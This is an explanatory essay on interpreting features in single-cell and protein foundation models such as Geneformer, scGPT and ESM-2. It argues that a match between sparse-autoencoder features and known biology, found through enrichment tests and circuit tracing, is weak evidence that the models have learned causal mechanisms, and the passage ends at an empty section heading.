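# Biological plausibility as evidence for learned circuits: why a matching story is a weak test

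## What does it mean to read a model's feature as a biological mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that explains a neural network's output by the causal processes inside the network. Most of this work concerns language models, but some concerns networks trained on biological data, such as gene activity in single cells or the amino-acid sequences of proteins. Researchers look inside such a network for components that respond to something recognisable, such as the genes of one pathway or the binding site of an enzyme, and compare what they find with what biologists already know. When the two agree, researchers may conclude both that they know how the network works and that the network has captured how the cell works. These conclusions need different evidence, and a match with known biology can easily be mistaken for evidence of both.

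### What the models predict

A person's cells carry nearly the same genes but use them to very different degrees. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures this use by counting the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells. The counts for one cell form its expression profile, and public collections now hold tens or hundreds of millions of these profiles. A single-cell foundation model is a large neural network that learns from such a collection without labels, by predicting hidden parts of each profile from the rest.

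Two leading models, Geneformer and scGPT, do this exercise differently. Geneformer's developers describe its current version in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026). Geneformer receives a cell's genes in ranked order, starting with the gene that is most active relative to its own usual level, but doesn't receive the counts. The program hides 15% of the genes, and Geneformer predicts each hidden one from a vocabulary of 20,271. The largest version has 316 million parameters and learned from about 104 million human cells. The developers left out cancer cells and immortalised cell lines because heavy mutation may change what a gene does.

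scGPT works with expression levels. It sorts each cell's values into 50 bins and predicts the bin of a hidden gene, as Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, explain. It does so once from the visible genes alone and then again with the help of a vector that summarises the whole cell.

Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein's chain, from the visible ones. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that these models mostly store coevolutionary patterns and have learned little of the underlying physics. Two positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, since a change at one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. A model can learn that pairing from sequences alone, without representing contact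 or fit.

Models differ in how well they do these exercises. Kedzierska and colleagues found that scGPT, working from visible genes alone, did worse than a rule that always guesses the average. An early, much smaller Geneformer ordered genes in a way that correlated only modestly with their true order (median 0.56). The newer Geneformer does better. Chen and colleagues report that even a version trained on a tenth of the data clearly beats guessing the most common gene at each rank. A feature describes how the network actually works, including on the parts of the exercise it does badly.

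### Why good prediction need not teach cause and effect

Genes that vary together help predict one another. The 2025 review *Single-cell foundation models* notes that a network which infers hidden genes must capture co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells. Co-expression is compatible with many causal arrangements, and a small invented example shows why training error can't be used to distinguish them.

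Suppose 40% of cells have genes A and B both switched on, 40% have neither, 10% have only A and 10% have only B. Among cells with A on, B is on in 80% (0.4 divided by 0.5). A network that has learned this figure predicts B from A as well as anything can. These percentages could arise because A switches on B, because B switches on A, or because a third gene switches on both, and the network's error is the same in each case. Silencing A would distinguish the first case from the other two. If A switches on B, then B would be on in only 20% of cells, the rate already seen where A is off. In the other two cases, B would stay on in 50%. Profiles of undisturbed cells do not contain this difference.

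This argument shows that a model need not learn causal structure, but not that it cannot. Real profiles cover thousands of genes across many tissues and diseases, and some causal arrangements fit all of these data better than others. The review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* (2026) describes the hope behind pretraining, which is that patterns of covariation that recur across so many settings encode general regularities. Chen and colleagues go further and credit Geneformer with an understanding of "gene network dynamics". They report that the largest version can tell the targets of the gene NOTCH1 from non-targets without any data from experiments on NOTCH1. So the network has learned something related to regulation. But the expression of one regulator's targets also tends to rise and fall together, so a network that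 had learned only co-expression might pass the same test.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Each of the 18 layers in the 316-million-parameter Geneformer represents every gene in an input profile as a vector of 1,152 numbers, called the gene's activations at that layer. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has numbers for. It stores each thing as a direction, meaning a particular mix of many numbers, and the directions overlap slightly.

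A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to recover those directions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one for each layer of Geneformer and published the features as an atlas. The activations came from 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia line that grows indefinitely in the laboratory. Geneformer's developers had excluded this kind of cell from training. The autoencoder processes each activation vector x as follows.

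```
h  = E(x − μ) + b      encode: give every feature a score
z  = TopK(h)           keep the k largest scores, set the rest to zero
x′ = Dz + μ            decode: rebuild the activations
loss = ‖x − x′‖²       squared distance between original and rebuilt
```

Here μ is the average activation vector, E and D are tables of numbers, and b is a set of offsets. Training adjusts E, D and b. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The atlas has 4,608 features per layer and k = 32, so the autoencoder rewrites each vector of 1,152 numbers as a mix of at most 32 of the layer's 4,608 directions. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the rule of keeping the k largest values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) later applied it to GPT-4 with 16 million features.

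Suppose, in a toy case with vectors of two numbers, four features and k = 1, that the centred vector x − μ is (2, 3) and the four directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). For simplicity, each feature's score is the overlap between its direction and the vector, so the scores are 2, 3, 3.6 and −0.2. The autoencoder keeps only the third feature, which has the highest score, and rebuilds the vector as 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88). The squared error is 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.04. Without the third direction in the dictionary, the best reconstruction would have been (0, 3), with a squared error of 4. Training repeats this over a million vectors per layer and shifts the directions until the average error stops falling.

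The loss measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. It has no term for biology or for what Geneformer does with the activations afterwards. A low loss also doesn't guarantee sensible features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly and still have no structure, since it could keep a separate direction for each one. Real dictionaries reconstruct activations only partly. At Geneformer's first layer, layer 0, the atlas features account for 83.9% of the variance in the activations.

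### From a feature to a label

At this stage, a feature is a numbered direction. Feature 1573 at layer 0 (F1573 from here on) got its "mitosis" label from a standard genomics procedure.

Kendiukhov first ranked genes by their average activation of the feature and took the top 20. For F1573, the list includes MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, which a cell biologist would immediately recognise as genes involved in cell division. Pathologists stain for the protein MKI67 encodes to count dividing cells, TOP2A untangles DNA, CDK1 triggers cell division, and CENPF and AURKB help attach and separate the chromosomes.

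Next comes an enrichment test, which replaces the biologist's recognition with arithmetic. Databases such as Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome sort genes into named sets, by process or pathway. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that 20 genes drawn at random would overlap a named set at least as much as the real list does. With N genes in total, K of them in the set, and m of the 20 in the overlap, that probability is

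```
p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, 20 − i) / C(N, 20),   for i from m to 20
```

where C(n, r) counts the ways to choose r items from n. Suppose N is 10,000 and K is 200. A random list of 20 would contain 0.4 members of the set on average. If the real list contains five, p is about 0.00004.

One such result would be convincing on its own, but the procedure tests every feature against many sets. If a feature is tested against 1,000 sets, about 50 would have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Kendiukhov therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one below 0.05 × (its rank) / (the number of tests), and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to about 5%. With 1,000 tests, if only one result stands out, its p-value must be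 below 0.00005, so the hypothetical five-gene overlap would just pass.

F1573 had significant results in Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome and STRING, a database of protein interactions. The atlas lists none for it in the fifth database, TRRUST, which records which transcription factors control which genes.

Finally, someone has to choose a name for each feature. At layer 0 the atlas contains 23,959 significant pairings of a feature with a database term, spread over some 2,700 features, or about nine terms per labelled feature. The short name in a table is chosen from these terms, and it can be broader than what the feature responds to. Gao and colleagues warn of this "illusion" of interpretability in language models. Their example is a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "responds to *stop*" gets a high score because it covers every case in which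 the feature is active, although it also covers many in which the feature is inactive.

Labels for protein features also depend on scoring choices. Simon and Zou compared the positions where a feature is active with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They scored the agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's hits that are right) with recall (the share of the annotated region it hits). One feature responds to just two positions in the tyrosine recombinases, a family of DNA-cutting enzymes. Its precision is perfect, but the annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. When Simon and Zou counted recall per region instead of per amino acid, the same feature scored 1. The adjustment is reasonable, since a feature should not score poorly for being precise, but the choice to make it does not follow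 from the protein's biology.

### Attention weights and circuits

Researchers read several parts of a model as biology, including its features and its attention weights. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, networks in which each gene's vector draws information from other genes' vectors at every layer, and an attention weight sets how much it draws from each. If the vector for gene B draws heavily on gene A's, researchers may read the weight as "A regulates B". Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, lists that reading among the field's largely untested assumptions. A high weight doesn't have to mean that A regulates B, because in the example above B's activity predicts A's well whichever gene regulates the other.

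*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are units such as neurons or SAE features and the edges represent the causal influence of one node on another. To find edges in Geneformer, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off one feature at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed (*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*). One strong edge runs from layer-0 feature F3717, labeled "DNA repair", to a layer-6 feature for the kinetochore, the structure that attaches chromosomes to the spindle. Switching off F3717 lowers the kinetochore feature's activity by about 3.5 standard deviations. Kendiukhov reads the edge as a known biological mechanism in which damaged DNA triggers a checkpoint that halts cell division.

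The atlas gives F3717 a different name, "cell cycle (G2/M)", after the stage just before division. Its top genes there include CDK1 and CDC20. Under that name, the same edge connects one cell-division feature to another, and the interpretation no longer involves DNA damage. The measurement of the edge is as good as before, but the biology a reader infers from it has changed because of the label.

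### Three claims about one feature

To say that Geneformer "has a mitosis feature" can mean three things, and F1573 illustrates all of them.

The weakest claim is a biological match, meaning that the genes that activate F1573 agree with sets that biologists have recorded under mitosis. The enrichment test is the right tool for this claim, which is about a gene list and some databases, and the claim holds for F1573.

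A stronger claim is that F1573 is part of the model's mechanism. Philosophers of science use "mechanism" for a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies their work to neural networks. In Geneformer, the phenomenon is the prediction of hidden genes, so the claim is that the model predicts them partly by using F1573.

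The match could hold even if the later layers did not use F1573. The five genes are active in the same cells, so their activation vectors plausibly have something in common, and an autoencoder that can use only 32 features per vector lowers its error by giving the common part its own direction. But suppose that when AURKB is hidden, the later layers use some other part of the vectors, such as whatever identifies CDK1 individually. F1573 would still respond to all five genes and pass the enrichment test, yet deleting it would not change the prediction of AURKB. Williams and colleagues distinguish the internal component (the "vehicle") from what it stands for (the "content"), and they stress that correlation between the two is not enough, because the system has to use the information. Ablation tests this by setting the feature to zero, running the remaining layers and seeing which predictions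 get worse. The atlas includes ablations of fifty features, all at layer 11. F1573 is at layer 0, so it was not ablated, and its place in the atlas is based on its gene list.

The strongest claim is that F1573 captures how its genes act on one another in the cell. Even if an ablation showed that Geneformer relies on F1573 to predict AURKB from CDK1 and the rest, it would not establish this claim. Geneformer could group the five genes whether each one switches on the next or a single transcription factor switches on all five as division approaches, and it could use F1573 heavily and accurately in either case. Distinguishing these mechanisms requires intervening on cells, for instance with CRISPRi, which turns down one chosen gene so that researchers can measure what happens to the others.

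The strongest claim is that genes in a living cell influence one another in the way the network's connections run. This is still an open question, but the claim looks safer than it is because mitosis itself is beyond doubt. A textbook label can make a feature seem as well established as the process it names, but our certainty about cell division does not extend to direction 1573 in a space of 1,152 dimensions.

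### Plausible and faithful explanations

Research on language had met a version of this problem earlier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They credit the terms to earlier authors but object that researchers keep conflating the two. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

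Two of their guidelines apply to biological labels. The first is that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The second excludes "gold labels", the answers that people have marked as correct, because they reflect people's expectations about what the model *should* do. A pathway database is a collection of gold labels, so by this standard an enrichment test measures plausibility, even though it produces a p-value.

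Gene Ontology condenses decades of experiments, so agreement with it means more than a reader's approval. But those experiments were done on cells and organisms, not on Geneformer. Jacovi and Goldberg's reason for the rule, that an explanation has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, also applies here. If Geneformer predicted AURKB from some quirk of how one laboratory prepared its samples, the faithful explanation would describe that quirk and would match nothing in any pathway database.

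A feature's usefulness also doesn't show that the model relies on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers. Similarly, Simon and Zou use features from ESM-2 to suggest annotations missing from protein databases, and these suggestions can be correct whether or not the model relies on the features.

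Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. For F1573, it would therefore make sense to ask how much of Geneformer's skill with mitosis genes passes through the feature, and in which cells. Even a complete answer would describe only the network. If the network predicts from co-expression, a faithful explanation would describe its use of co-expression, and the cell's mechanism would still need a separate test.

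*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that any such test must be able to refute the explanation. The enrichment test could have come out negative for F1573, which would have left the name "mitosis" without support. But no result of that test could have shown that Geneformer does not use the feature, or that the five genes do not affect one another.

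## Why do researchers treat a match with known biology as confirmation?

Researchers can often check a feature in a biological model against facts that other people established without the model. Curators have spent decades recording which genes belong to which pathway and which amino acids form which binding site, and laboratories have reduced the activity of thousands of genes one at a time and measured the effects. If someone labels a feature in a language model "sarcasm", other people can read the examples and agree or disagree, but they have nowhere to look up the right answer. Kendiukhov argues that this difference makes biological models perhaps the best place to test interpretability methods.

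### Checking features against the answer key

Researchers had already tested SAEs on networks that process chess and Othello, where the board position shows whether a feature's label is right. Simon and Zou think protein annotations could serve a similar purpose, although reading them takes more expertise.

The InterPLM study used the smallest version of ESM-2, with 8 million parameters and six layers. It expanded each layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features and scored every feature against 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, including binding sites, structural patterns and short sequence motifs. With about 4.4 million pairings per layer and five activation thresholds tried for each, some good scores would turn up by luck. The study therefore selected pairings with an F1 above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and counted only those that passed again on another 25,000. Up to 2,548 features per layer passed,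 covering up to 143 concepts. Among the original neurons, at most 46 per layer passed, covering 15 concepts.

Part of that gap comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 32 features for every neuron. As a share of the total, the best results are about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. Still, the thousands of features that pass on new proteins are not just chance matches from the search.

In the study's most persuasive case, a feature led to a label missing from the Swiss-Prot database. Feature f/939 responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in certain enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, except one. Simon and Zou looked that protein up in another database, InterPro, and found a Nudix motif there. *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic, cites the case as evidence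 that the model has "genuinely learned to recognize meaningful biological patterns". But outside reviewers of Simon and Zou's study asked whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have suggested the same label. If so, f/939 is still a good Nudix detector, but it may have learned to detect the motif from the same sequence similarity that BLAST uses.

Researchers can also check features against experimental results. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes many variants of a protein and measures how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such measurements with SAE features that carry labels like "kinase domain". The protein loses more function when a mutation silences a labelled feature at more positions. The researchers had not trained anything on the measurements, so this agreement is harder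 to dismiss than agreement with a database.

The databases are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that by 2025 curators had entered only about 350 motifs in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database. In InterPLM, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features across layers. Many of the others are plainly not noise. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude write descriptions of 1,200 features and then use them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each one. The predictions correlated well with the real values (median 0.72). Because a feature without a match might be either noise or biology that nobody has catalogued, researchers can use the databases to confirm a feature but seldom to reject one.

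### How much of a single-cell model has a label

Kendiukhov's atlases apply the same idea to gene activity. They contain 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. These totals mostly reflect a choice of dictionary size, since Kendiukhov fixed the number of features per layer in advance (2,048 for each of scGPT's 12 layers) and subtracted only the few hundred that never became active. The share of features that match something is the actual finding:

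| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Features with at least one database match | 43,241 | 7,595 |
| Share of all features | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Lowest layer | 45.4% (layer 8) | 28.7% (layer 2) |
| Highest layer | 58.6% (layer 0) | 33.9% (layer 9) |

Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's lower rate may come from its use of expression levels, which could spread information more evenly over the features. But the Geneformer autoencoders were trained on a single leukaemia cell line and the scGPT ones on immune, kidney and lung cells, so the difference between the two columns can't be attributed to the models alone.

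In Geneformer, the labelling rate falls towards the middle layers, recovers around layers 10 and 11, and mostly declines again near the output. Kendiukhov interprets this as a progression from molecular machinery through abstract computation to broader cellular programmes. This interpretation is attractive and resembles what people say about language models, but the rate would also drop if the middle layers held less biology, or biology that the five databases cover badly.

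Kendiukhov also writes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts. That number is too high, because nearly half of the features it counts have no label, and some labels recur. For example, two of the most specific features at layer 11 are both named for the microtubules of the mitotic spindle. Even so, tens of thousands of features match a database that neither Geneformer nor the autoencoder had access to.

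### Agreement that nobody trained for

People who trust these matches put great weight on the models' lack of access to biological labels. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) stress that they extracted their features from ESM-2 "in a completely unsupervised fashion". Neither ESM-2 nor the autoencoder received any labels, yet many of the features for whole proteins were closely associated with Gene Ontology terms, at every level of the hierarchy. Others corresponded to particular enzyme families or to proteins involved in smell and taste. Gujral told MIT News, in *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, that "you aren't training it to be interpretable", and that interpretability results from making the representation very sparse.

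If the features were arbitrary directions, this much agreement would be a very strange coincidence. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, cites an example involving attention weights. In a protein model trained without any folded structures, up to 63% of the strong attention weights connect amino acids that sit close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

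Anthropic's notes give a reason to expect such agreement, since a model has to develop some understanding of its data to predict it well. Biology shaped the sequences, so representing the biology helps a model predict them. This argument does not extend to every autoencoder. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses biological labels to guide training, so a match with those labels is partly a result of that guidance.

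The InterProt study is the best example of the argument. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the autoencoder features, to predict where in the cell a protein ends up. The probe's training data included each protein's location but not how the protein gets there.

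Cells send many proteins to the nucleus using nuclear localisation signals, short stretches of sequence that the transport machinery recognises. Some of these signals have two parts, with clusters of the amino acids lysine and arginine on either side of a linker about 10 to 12 positions long. When Adams and colleagues looked at the features with the largest weights for "nucleus", they found several that respond to such signals. One responds strongly to both ends of the two-part signal, even when the linker varies in length. Adams and colleagues note that if biologists had not already known about these signals, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis to test.

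The same method also produced less impressive results, including one from a probe that predicted which parts of a protein form a helix. At layer 4, the probe's top feature for helices detected proline, an amino acid that disrupts hydrogen bonds and often sits at a helix's edge. Adams and colleagues interpret this as a sign that layer 4 has no general helix feature and that the probe is relying on a weak correlation with one amino acid. A paper could easily have presented the same result as a discovery that ESM-2 has learned the chemistry of helix formation, because the proline feature agrees with textbook chemistry just as the nuclear signals agree with textbook cell biology. The two differ in how much of the task they explain, which a match with the textbook doesn't measure.

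### Agreement between models

A match in one network could still be a quirk of its design or training, but that becomes less likely if a second network with a different design matches the same biology. Kendiukhov makes this argument for Geneformer and scGPT, which differ in depth, width and how they encode expression. In both, the features fall into a few modules (groups that tend to be active together), with 6 to 12 per layer in Geneformer and 5 to 7 in scGPT. Since Geneformer's dictionaries are more than twice as large, Kendiukhov infers that the number of programmes an autoencoder can find depends more on biology than on the model. In the circuit tracing, both models also connect 1,142 of the same pairs of biological domains, over ten times as many as expected by chance.

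Protein models show a similar pattern. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes an analysis that tested eight models from two families, ESM2 and AMPLIFY, for 22 concepts taken from annotations of human proteins. Simple chemical properties and short motifs are clearest in the early layers, followed by local folds such as helices, and then whole domains in the middle layers.

The module counts are the weakest part of this case. Kendiukhov used the same resolution setting for both models, and this setting controls how finely the algorithm divides the features into modules, so it may partly explain why the counts are similar. The shared wiring is more convincing because it concerns which biology the models connect, not just how many modules they have.

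But convergence can only rule out explanations that differ between the models. Geneformer and scGPT both learned from human cells, in which the same genes are active together. If each had learned only co-expression, they would still converge, especially on the pathways whose genes vary together most clearly. Their agreement is good evidence that the structure comes from the data, but it doesn't show whether that structure is gene regulation or only co-expression.

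### What the researchers claim

The researchers who built these catalogues are mostly more careful than their papers' titles might suggest. Adams and colleagues say their features can help generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms, but warn that some of their interpretations may be incomplete or wrong. Simon and Zou say that their proposed binding sites need further validation, and that it is not yet clear how features contribute to predicting hidden amino acids. Kendiukhov claims that the two single-cell models have internalised organised biological knowledge, but denies that they have learned much about which gene controls which. Gujral describes the discovery of new biology as something for the future, when models are much more powerful. Anthropic, whose notes are among the more enthusiastic sources, says in them that biological validation requires laboratory experiments.

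Researchers tend to give a match with known biology more weight when they use it to support other findings. In a typical example, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that track heat resistance in nanobodies (small antibody fragments). These include known stabilising factors, such as disulfide bonds, and amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The known factors make the new candidates look more credible. This is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, since a method that missed disulfide bonds would inspire little confidence. But the known and new features are different directions in the network, so one can be meaningful while another reflects a chance pattern in the training set.

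### What a match has to rule out

A match supports a mechanism only to the extent that the match would be unlikely without that mechanism. This condition is easy to overlook because the tests already come with small p-values. But Fisher's test compares a feature's top genes with 20 genes drawn at random, and hardly anyone thinks Geneformer's features are random lists. The serious alternative is that the features reflect co-expression, which would also produce lists full of genes from one pathway.

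Kendiukhov's atlas contains a clear example of a high score that is weak evidence. To test whether the unlabelled features were noise, Kendiukhov checked whether they belonged to modules that also contained labelled ones. At layer 0, 98.4% did, but almost any feature would pass this test because the layer has only six modules, which together cover 99.3% of its features. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and concludes only that most of the unlabelled features are probably not random noise.

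It can be harder to see that the condition has failed when the match comes with a good story. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has a well-known feature for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. The feature also responds to CRISPR arrays, where bacteria keep fragments of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences as a memory of past infections. Anthropic's notes report that the feature stayed active when researchers scrambled the spacers but stopped responding when they scrambled the repeats. The notes conclude that Evo 2 has learned the functional relationship between viruses and bacterial immunity. But a scrambled spacer no longer contains viral DNA, and a feature that had only learned to respond to whatever lies between such repeats would behave the same way.

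*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, later tested the feature on a wider set of genomes. The feature identified prophages clearly in some genomes, but in others it gave a noisy signal or responded to unrelated regions. As a detector it scored 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, somewhat below the 0.680 of an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2. The feature often does respond to prophages, but its label is a poor basis for predicting what it will do in a new genome.

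Simon and Zou excluded one of the easier alternatives, that the matches didn't depend on anything ESM-2 had learned. When they shuffled the model's weights and repeated their analysis, no feature matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot. For Geneformer's mitosis feature, the corresponding comparison would be a network that had learned only which genes are active together. If that network also produced a feature with the same top genes, including CDK1 and AURKB, the mitosis label would be no evidence that Geneformer had learned anything more.

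## How much should a match raise our confidence?

Probability theory can measure how strongly a match supports the claimed mechanism. The result depends on how often a match occurs when the mechanism is present and how often it occurs when the mechanism is absent.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is one of these rates divided by the other. It determines how far we should move the odds of the claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

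```
likelihood ratio     = P(match | mechanism) / P(match | no mechanism)
odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers start with a probability of 0.2 that a feature captures a causal process in the cell, which makes the odds 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Features that capture such a process match a pathway database 90% of the time, and other features match 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a match raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to only about 0.27. Now suppose that features that capture a causal process pass a stricter test 70% of the time, and other features pass it 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.05 = 14, so a pass raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.78. The stricter test misses more of the real mechanisms, but a pass is much stronger evidence because other features rarely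 pass.

A simple example shows why a match is weak evidence that a feature captures a causal process. Suppose that, of 300 features, 60 capture a causal process, 160 reflect only co-expression and 80 are noise. Suppose also that noise never matches a database, while causal and co-expression features each match 90% of the time. Then 54 causal features and 144 co-expression features match, so the causal share rises from 20% to 27%. This increase comes entirely from removing the noise, because the ratio of causal to co-expression features is still three to eight.

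More matches of the same kind wouldn't help. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome describe many of the same genes, so a co-expression feature that matches one will usually match the others for the same reason. F1573, the mitosis feature, matches four databases. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each match would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.56, but this is valid only if co-expression features that match one database are no more likely than other co-expression features to match the next.

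A match can be much better evidence than this when the rival explanations are weak. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a measurement in Pythia, a family of small language models. The researchers labelled each feature with the next token (roughly, the next word) that was most over-represented where the feature was active. They then subtracted the feature and checked whether predictions of that token got worse by more than predictions of other tokens. This happened for 45% of strongly labelled features, but for only 0.5% of control features, which were about as active but had other labels. The odds of passing the test were therefore about 160 times higher for features with the matching label. More than half of the strongly labelled features still failed, though some of these may be false negatives, because even in the models where the test worked best, it missed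 a tenth of the directions that the researchers had built to pass.

Those labels came from what the model predicts, which leaves little room for another explanation. A pathway label is much further from Geneformer's output. For single-cell models, we also have direct evidence about the ratio's denominator. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2026) reports that random directions received Gene Ontology and Reactome labels at least as often as the features of trained autoencoders did. If that also holds for Geneformer, a label is no evidence that an autoencoder has found a meaningful direction.

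### Severe tests and plausible stories

In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without using prior probabilities. In her view, data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. In the invented example, 40% of false claims would fail the database match and 95% would fail the stricter test.

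A claim can be very probable without having passed a test that meets this standard. If researchers had started at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the weak match would have raised their confidence to 0.93, but it would have been just as poor a test. Mayo (2019), in *Severe testing*, treats being well tested and being highly probable as different goals. A textbook label can make a claim about Geneformer look probable without testing it.

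*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an extreme example from physics of a test with no severity. Researchers who simplify the description of a moving system usually require that the simplified version predict its own future. A version that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, since zero stays zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and the five failures came from a numerical problem. When the test also required the simplified version to preserve some measurable quantities of the original system, the all-zero version failed on all 129.

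Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised fellow evolutionary biologists who divided an organism into traits and proposed an adaptive story for each one. They complained that biologists accepted these stories simply because they were plausible. If a trait looked badly designed, biologists could call it a compromise between competing demands and still treat it as a product of adaptation.

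The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangular spaces that form wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. They form whether or not anyone decorates them, but in St Mark's in Venice they hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. Similarly, a network that has to predict hidden genes will probably develop directions for genes that vary together, whether or not it represents any causal process. A good label can make such a direction look as if it were there to represent one.

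Gould and Lewontin's essay was itself very persuasive, partly because of its style. Queller (1995) lists wordplay, satire and caricature of opponents among the essay's devices, then tries to use the same devices against it. A sceptical explanation such as co-expression can also win acceptance by sounding right, so it should have to make predictions too.

### The DNA damage cascade in Geneformer

In the circuit-tracing study, Kendiukhov claims that Geneformer has a circuit for the sequence in which a cell detects damaged DNA, activates a checkpoint and stops dividing. This claim is detailed enough to examine in this way.

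1. Run Geneformer on a cell and record the activations at every layer.
2. At the source layer, use the autoencoder to work out what one feature contributes to the activations, and subtract that contribution.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations.
4. At each later layer, score every feature with and without the alteration, and take the difference.
5. Repeat this for 200 cells, and divide the mean difference by its standard deviation to get an effect size, d.

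A pair of features counts as an edge if the effect size d is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the difference has the same sign in more than 70% of the cells. Subtracting only one feature's contribution is a careful choice because it keeps the part of the activations that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. Kendiukhov's program keeps a running mean and variance of the differences, so d seems to measure how consistent a change is from cell to cell. If removing one feature lowers another by an average of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, then d is −2, however active the second feature normally is.

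Kendiukhov traced 120 source features in K562 leukaemia cells with no genes knocked down. There were 30 features from each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15, all chosen for their rich labels. From 24,776 runs, the study reports 52,116 edges to 26,338 different features, with a mean absolute effect size of 1.05. (Its separate counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872, and it doesn't explain the difference.) Only 4.3% of the edges have an absolute effect size above 2, so the edge from F3717 to the kinetochore feature, at −3.47, is among the strongest.

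The cascade is clearest with a second set of autoencoders, which Kendiukhov trained on K562 cells together with immune, kidney and lung cells:

| Source | Target | d | Shared database terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA damage response (layer 0) | DNA damage response (layer 5) | −3.84 | 72 |
| DNA damage response (layer 5) | G2/M transition (layer 17) | −2.66 | 75 |
| DNA damage response (layer 0) | G2/M transition (layer 17) | −2.30 | 65 |

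The G2/M checkpoint holds damaged cells back just before they divide. Kendiukhov describes the cascade as "precisely the sequence known from decades of cell biology research".

Kendiukhov intervened on the features, so the edges are solid evidence that Geneformer's later layers depend on these directions. But their biological meaning depends on the labels, as the two names for F3717 showed.

### Why co-expression predicts the same edges

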